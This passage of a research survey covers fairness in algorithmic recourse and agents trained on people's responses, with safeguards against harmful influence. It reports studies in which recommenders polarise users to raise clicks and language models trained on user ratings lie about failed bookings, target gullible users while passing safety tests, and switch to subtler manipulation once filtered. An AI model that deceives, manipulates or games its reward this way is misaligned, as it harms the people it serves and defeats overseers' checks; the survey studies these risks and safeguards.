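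Effort-to-recourse is the average total increase in score among applicants who were rejected at first and later accepted. Time-to-recourse is the average number of rounds these applicants needed. Effort-to-recourse doesn't capture how hard the increase was to achieve, so if the same gain takes more work in the disadvantaged group, the real disparity is larger than the measured one.

The table shows the results for the largest starting gap. The effort ratio is the disadvantaged group's effort divided by the advantaged group's, and extra rounds are how many more rounds the disadvantaged group took.

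| Expected improvement per round | Measure | No remedy | Reserved places | Data augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Effort ratio | 1.64 | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| | Extra rounds | 1.57 | 0.04 | 2.48 | 0.02 |
| Advantaged group improves twice as much | Effort ratio | 1.43 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 0.95 |
| | Extra rounds | 2.53 | −0.03 | 3.30 | −0.05 |
| Disadvantaged group improves twice as much | Effort ratio | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
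| | Extra rounds | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

When the groups had no starting gap and improved equally, the effort ratio was 1.00 and they took almost the same time. With the largest gap, successful applicants from the disadvantaged group had to improve 64% more and wait 1.57 rounds longer than those from the other group. Acceptance rates were nearly equal between the groups in every setting, so an institution that checked only those rates would have missed the differences in effort and waiting time.

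Working harder helped the disadvantaged group surprisingly little. When the group improved twice as much per round and had no starting gap, its successful applicants got in 1.34 rounds sooner than the other group's. With the largest starting gap, they got in 0.17 rounds sooner.

### Reserving places for each group

Bell and colleagues' remedy, Circumstance-Normalized Selection, gives each group places in proportion to its size and awards them to the group's highest scorers. With two equal groups and 100 places, each gets 50. Applicants then compete only with people from similar circumstances, and the difference in waiting time almost disappears.

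The remedy doesn't always reduce the difference in effort. Bell and colleagues write that it still helps when the disadvantaged group improves faster, but in their table it raises the effort ratio at every starting gap. With no gap, the ratio rises from 1.06 to 1.37. This makes sense, because if both groups wait equally long, members of the group that improves more each round will have done more by the time they get in.

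Data augmentation, an earlier method, adds the recommended profiles to the training data and retrains the model each round. It reduced the effort ratio but often made the disadvantaged group wait even longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that it makes the recommended score easier to reach, so more people compete for the same places. They recommend combining data augmentation with reserved places unless waiting time is the only concern, in which case reserved places alone are probably enough.

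Another method moves the decision boundary so that rejected applicants from both groups are equally far from it. In one experiment, the boundary gradually turned around until people were advised to lower their feature values.

Reserving places changes who gets in but not how many people do. Some people will get places ahead of higher scorers from the other group, and Bell and colleagues leave the size of this disadvantage to future work. They also suggest that an institution could judge returning applicants only by how much they have improved. That would reward Dawn's progress, but it could give people a reason to make their first application look worse.

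Both measures count only people who eventually get in. Bell and colleagues say that including the effort of people who never got in did not change their findings. But nobody in their simulation gives up, so it can't show whether longer waits drive out more of the disadvantaged group. If applicants had a 10% chance of quitting after each refusal, someone who needed two more rounds than another applicant would be 19% less likely to still be applying when she could get in.

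Real data on these questions are scarce. Bell and colleagues know of no public dataset that tracks people who receive recourse and act on it. The closest practice they found is the reason codes that American lenders give to people refused credit. One code is for applicants who have too many bank cards with high balances, but it doesn't specify how many is too many.

### SCARF: a shared budget instead of limited places

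*Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness* (Gumucio and Zhang, 2026) examines whether advice can narrow the differences between groups over time. In its framework, SCARF, the decision model stays fixed and accepts everyone with a score of at least 0.5. Places are unlimited, so one person's success doesn't prevent another's. Help is limited, because the changes recommended to everyone over all time steps must fit within one budget. The framework therefore suits a training programme with limited funds better than a university with limited places.

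SCARF trains a neural network to recommend a sequence of changes for each person. It doesn't use reinforcement learning. Two other networks simulate how each change affects a person's other features and how the profile develops afterwards. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

- The short-term term is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates, averaged over the time steps.
- The long-term term is the distance between the distributions of the two groups' features.
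- The improvement term penalises low scores, which gives the network a reason to help both groups. Without it, the groups could become equal by being equally badly off.

Gumucio and Zhang tested SCARF on synthetic data and on data based on Taiwanese credit records. The Taiwanese starting profiles were real, but the researchers wrote the rules for how they changed afterwards. Under these rules, repaying a loan improves a borrower's profile and defaulting worsens it, so accepting someone before they are ready can harm them.

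On the synthetic data, a method that enforced equal acceptance rates kept short-term differences between the groups small, but long-term differences in their features grew quickly. SCARF's short-term differences were slightly larger at first but came close to the other method's by the end, and its long-term differences shrank. Results on the Taiwanese data were similar, and larger budgets generally reduced both kinds of difference.

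They also prove that spreading help over several steps brings at least as much total gain as saving it all for the last one. The proof assumes diminishing returns and that people's profiles stay the same if they receive no help. The second assumption doesn't hold in their synthetic data, where each group's features also drift over time. The result still reasonably supports helping people early, but it doesn't show how to divide the budget.

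SCARF generates the whole plan from a person's starting profile, so it can't revise the advice if a step fails. Gumucio and Zhang describe it as a reference framework that isn't designed to find the best schedule or adapt it along the way. They also didn't test it with limited places. If places were limited, the same help could still move some from one group to the other, but everyone's improvement would raise the threshold, and some people would use their share of the budget and still be refused.

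## Agents rewarded for people's responses: evidence of harmful influence and proposed safeguards

A recourse agent is meant to influence applicants, for example to save more money or finish a degree, so banning all influence would defeat its purpose. Designers instead have to separate the influence applicants want from the influence they would object to, and a reward based on people's behaviour doesn't make that distinction by itself.

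The argument for concern has four premises:

1. The agent's reward depends on what people do.
2. The agent can change what people do in several ways.
3. Training favours whichever way earns the most reward.
4. People would reject some of these ways if they understood them.

If all four hold, training can produce an agent that influences people in ways they would reject, even though nobody intended it. This outcome isn't certain, because acceptable kinds of influence may earn just as much reward.

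### Testing the premises on recourse

Only some recourse systems reward the agent for people's responses. In FASTAR and ROSE, rewards depend on the decision model's output for a profile, so applicants' responses don't affect them. The rewards for ARLIM and for the agent by Ceccon and colleagues depend on what applicants do with the advice.

The second premise is easier to accept because, in the durable-recourse simulation, a target score affects which changes people attempt, how often they succeed, when they reapply and whether they give up. Outside a simulation, advice could also change what people hope for and how much they trust the institution.

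The third premise depends on the training environment, because an agent can only learn to use effects that exist there. The simulated applicants all seek the same kind of place and their goals never change, so an agent trained on them can't learn to lower anyone's ambitions. But it could learn to benefit from weaker competitors giving up, since the simulation includes dropout.

An agent trained on real responses would have more to exploit. Suppose a lender's agent earns one point whenever an applicant gets a loan, and it can recommend how much to ask for. An applicant wants $30,000 to open a bakery. A plan for getting that loan has a 40% chance of success, while a plan for getting $8,000, enough for a market stall, has an 85% chance. The agent earns more on average by recommending the smaller loan. Some applicants would welcome this as realistic advice, but the reward doesn't measure the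 loss to an applicant who would rather have tried for the bakery.

An agent could also exploit compliance. In another invented example, 85% of people who complete a four-month plan are accepted, compared with 95% of those who complete a ten-month plan. The agent earns a point for each person who completes a plan and is accepted.

| Plan | Ordinary applicants who complete it | Expected reward | Compliant applicants who complete it | Expected reward |
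|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 80% | 0.68 | 95% | 0.81 |
| Ten months | 40% | 0.38 | 95% | 0.90 |

The agent gives ordinary applicants the short plan and compliant ones the long plan. A compliant applicant spends six more months to raise her chance of acceptance by about ten percentage points. She might agree to that, but she would probably object to being given the long plan because people like her seldom refuse. The durable-recourse agent can't single her out because applicants share a target, but a lender could by personalising targets with records of who had followed earlier advice.

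### Recommenders that change their users' tastes

The early experiments on this problem used recommender systems, which choose articles or videos and are often rewarded for clicks. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) separate two questions that the third premise treats as one. They call user tampering "learnable" if the agent can raise its reward by changing a user's opinions. The agent "exploits" it if its trained policy makes at least one recommendation that it would not have made if recommendations did not affect opinions.

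Their agent made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds, and no click probability could exceed 75%. Articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, an effect based on studies of social media.

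The agent learned a policy with three phases. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what the user liked and the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles. It then showed mostly left-wing articles to the user, who had by then become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to shift the centrist's views, because nothing it did could polarise that user.

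A rough calculation shows how this can increase clicks. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% click rate would get 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the 75% limit, the total would be 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that the agent kept converging on the harmful policy even though safer ones were available. However, the random phase would also have polarised users a little, so the comparison doesn't show how much reward a policy that caused no polarisation would have earned.

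*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect with a different model of users. Simulated users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected to see, and users with certain tastes were easier to engage because they chose more predictably. An agent trained for long-term engagement moved users' tastes far from where they started and made those tastes more alike. An agent trained for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree.

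Both papers built the opportunity into the simulation, so they show that standard training will find such an opportunity, but not how often real platforms offer one. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026), a recent follow-up that models users as acting partly from habit and partly by planning, has the same limit. When the recommender only maximised engagement, most users for whom the content was highly addictive became addicted, defined in the model as choosing short-term rewards too often. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform.

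### Language models trained on approval

A chatbot has many more ways to influence people than a list of articles does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users. The conversations covered four situations, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training:

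- Users who wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, got encouragement.
- Users whose flight booking had failed heard that it had succeeded, or the model tried to talk them out of the trip.
- Users who were unsure about doing something harmful heard less about the risks.
- Users with political opinions got strong agreement, however extreme their views.

In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the first group would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and treated everyone else properly. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. The researchers had described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, but report that the result didn't depend on that cue. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became harmful.

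OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) provides evidence from real users. It describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the changes weakened the main reward. The episode fits what Williams and colleagues found, although it wasn't a controlled test of the ratings alone.

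Approval can also be a poor measure for more mundane reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a model to earn "love" reactions, which people often give at the end of a conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimised version, which sometimes said goodbye for no reason.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

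People may not notice or mind such influence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. Brief conversations with a sycophantic model made participants more certain that they were right in a personal conflict, less willing to repair it, and more trusting of the model.

### How much carries over to recourse

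Agents that recommend recourse can do far less than a chatbot. They choose a target score and a set of feature changes from a fixed list, so they can't flatter an applicant, lie to her or leave out a risk. They also have fewer chances to learn about each person. The simulated news reader got 30 recommendations in one session, whereas an applicant might get two or three over two or three years.

An agent can use some of the chatbot's strategies without words, though. Setting a goal that makes an applicant stop applying is like talking a user out of a booking, because the agent avoids a bad result by ending the attempt. Targeting particular applicants requires only that something in their records predicts how they will respond.

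Average results could easily hide such targeting. If an agent gave 2% of applicants plans that took six months longer than necessary, the average plan would lengthen by less than four days.

The two kinds of system would also be more alike if a bank used a language model to present the recommendations and trained it on how many applicants rated the advice highly or came back. The model could then learn to overstate applicants' chances of approval, even if the agent that chose the feature changes worked perfectly. None of the experiments tested a recourse system, so it is unknown how likely this is.

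### Judging advice by aims that it can change

Advice can change what applicants want, so rewarding the agent for giving them what they want may not avoid these problems. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* using a dynamic-reward MDP, which adds to the usual state s a variable θ for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both s and θ, and the person's rating of what happens, R_θ(s, a, s′), depends on θ.

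Suppose a university rejects an applicant who wants to do a PhD in history. Its agent can help her strengthen that application or advise her to retrain for a PhD in data science, which has more places. After a year of retraining, she will want to be a data scientist. The table gives invented ratings for each year of each option, judged first by her present aims and then by the aims she would have after retraining.

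| Option | Rating if she wants history | Rating if she wants data science |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3 | 1 |
| Strengthen the history application | 4 | 1 |
| Retrain in data science | −2 | 8 |

Over three years, the better advice depends on whose ratings count:

- By her aims at the start, history scores 12 and data science −6.
- By her aims at the time, history scores 12 and data science −2 + 8 + 8 = 14.
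- By her aims at the end, history still scores 12, and data science scores 24.

An agent that uses her aims at the time or at the end therefore has a reason to change them. Using her aims at the start removes that reason in this case, but the agent would keep preparing her for history even if she lost interest for reasons of her own. Using people's initial aims can also leave them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that used his initial ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

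The answer also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. By her aims at the time, history leads after one year (4 against −2) and after two (8 against 6), and data science overtakes it only in the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for problems with two possible sets of aims and a change that can't be undone. If the change leads to a higher average rating in the long run than any policy that avoids it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will bring it about. Short horizons aren't reliably safe either, because clickbait brings in clicks immediately and erodes users' trust in the platform only later.

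The numbers could describe a student who discovers work she enjoys, or one whom the university talked out of her ambition because it had data science places to fill, so we can't tell from them whether the change of aims is good. Adding θ to the state lets the agent predict the change, but its designers still have to decide which ratings the agent should maximise.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of aims the person might come to have. In the example, it permits help with the history application, which scores 12 by her present aims, compared with 9 for no advice, and 3 by the new ones, the same as no advice. It forbids retraining, however grateful she might be later. If the help with history scored even slightly below no advice by her new aims, the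 university could not advise her at all. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this work, likewise concludes that the right objective cannot be determined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

### Penalties on induced shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose a safeguard that doesn't require a full answer to that question. They reward the recommender for choosing items that a user would also have enjoyed if she had different tastes that the designer considers safe. They use two sets of safe tastes, the user's original ones and those she would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

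The table shows how well the chosen items suited each set of tastes. The total is the penalised agent's training objective.

| Agent | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

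The penalised agent has the highest total because it was trained to maximise it. More informatively, its items still suited the users' original tastes, although it got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised long-term agent. The researchers call this loss slight, but a company might disagree. They got a similar improvement when they trained the agent on a model of users learned from past behaviour, although they assumed they knew how tastes translate into choices.

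For recourse, the penalty would have to apply to applicants' aims, not to their savings or qualifications, which the advice is supposed to change. The random baseline would not work, because random recourse advice might tell someone to change careers for no reason. A lender would instead need to know how people's aims develop without advice, and would probably have to observe some applicants who receive none. The penalty would also discourage welcome changes of mind.

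Livella and colleagues use a second learning module in place of a fixed penalty. One module earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation, and the other earns a point when she avoids content and loses one when she stays too long. In 200 simulations per type of user, the design reduced addictive behaviour, but many users eventually left the platform. Letting both modules learn from every interaction led to more stable, moderate use. A recourse system could pair an agent that gets people accepted with one that saves them effort, but if the second became too strong, applicants would give up.

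### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the agent's reason to influence certain things at all. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Political beliefs are one example. If Z(a) is the delicate part after action a, an ordinary agent maximises U(a, Z(a)). Their agent maximises

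U(a, Z(ā)),

where ā is a default action. It therefore gets no credit for any gain that comes from changing Z.

In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person blocks the short path. The agent could push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates the short path as if he were still standing there, so pushing him would gain it nothing, and it takes the long path. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

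A recourse designer could treat applicants' aims and willingness to continue as delicate. Suppose a target of 0.60 earns the agent 5.0 points and a target of 0.65 earns 5.3, but only because the higher target makes two competitors give up. Holding dropout at the level the 0.60 target would cause reduces the higher target's reward to 4.7, so the agent chooses 0.60.

The same calculation also removes a reason to treat people well, because an agent that gets no credit for driving applicants away is not penalized for doing so by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom do harm. Their recommender experiment did not meet this condition. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always became more interested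 in whatever they saw. Applicants' willingness to keep trying after a refusal may be no more stable than those tastes.

The method also needs a causal model, and ordinary experiments can't identify the required effects beyond a single time step. This is less of an obstacle for the durable-recourse agent, which trains in a simulation where the designer can compute those effects. But the designer still has to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly a moral question.

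### Limits on what the agent may recommend

FASTAR already blocks actions that break its rules, and a lender could add rules that cap the total effort of a plan, keep targets within a fixed distance of the last threshold, or forbid advising applicants to ask for a smaller loan. Such rules are easy to check and don't require a theory of preferences.

These safeguards apply to one recommendation at a time, but harm can come from the sequence. Every article in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation was appropriate to recommend to some user, yet the agent polarised users through the order in which it showed the articles.

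Blocking one kind of influence can also shift the agent to another. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce harm, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. In the bakery example, if the lender forbade advice to borrow less, the agent could still set such a demanding target for the full $30,000 that the applicant decides by herself to ask for $8,000.

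### A choice of plans

SafeAR and PEAR can already offer applicants several plans, which lets an applicant turn one down for reasons the agent has no information about. The bakery owner could see the odds for both loans and take the harder route.

This protects her less if the agent also chooses which plans she sees. An agent rewarded for successful loans could show her the $8,000 plan beside a needlessly slow plan for $30,000, and her decision would look voluntary. The course-planning experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues suggests that applicants who see two unsuitable plans might not look for a third.

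A separate program could supply one of the options by a fixed rule, such as choosing the plan that takes the least effort to get what the applicant originally asked for. That program should receive no reward that depends on her choice. She should also be able to reject every plan without losing the right to reapply.

### Measuring welfare separately

All of these safeguards could fail without affecting acceptance or completion rates. An applicant who stops reapplying may have found something better or lost hope, and the agent's records look the same in both cases. *Recommended Selves* (2026) makes this point about recommender systems, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen's argument that choices alone don't reveal what people prefer, so one also has to ask them.

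An institution could ask applicants about their aims before giving advice, then ask a year or two later how much work the plan took and whether they would choose it again. It would have to include people who gave up. It would also need to seek out members of small groups, because a random sample of 500 contains only about ten people from a group that makes up 2% of applicants. If all ten rated their advice 2 out of 5 instead of 4, the average rating would fall by only 0.04.

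*Position* (2026) argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, because optimising for short-term approval can conflict with their longer-term interests. OpenAI similarly promises in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Rewarding long-term satisfaction would help against flattery that people soon regret, but an agent can also raise satisfaction by changing what satisfies people. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to soothe a woman's worries about her health because she ends up happier than if it keeps urging her to eat well.

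The measure is therefore most useful as an audit that the agent never trains on, run by someone other than the institution that profits from its advice. Even then, satisfied answers don't prove that the influence was acceptable, since an applicant who has given up on history may sincerely say that she is glad. Comparing her answer with what she wanted before would at least show that her preferences had changed.

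### European rules on manipulation and explanation

European Union law treats manipulation and explanation separately. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. An agent that gave compliant applicants longer plans might fall outside both bans, because compliance isn't a listed vulnerability and a few wasted months may not count as significant harm. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice indicated that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal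 data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, but it describes a past decision and doesn't guarantee that an applicant who acts on it will be accepted. The AI Act also contains a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring.
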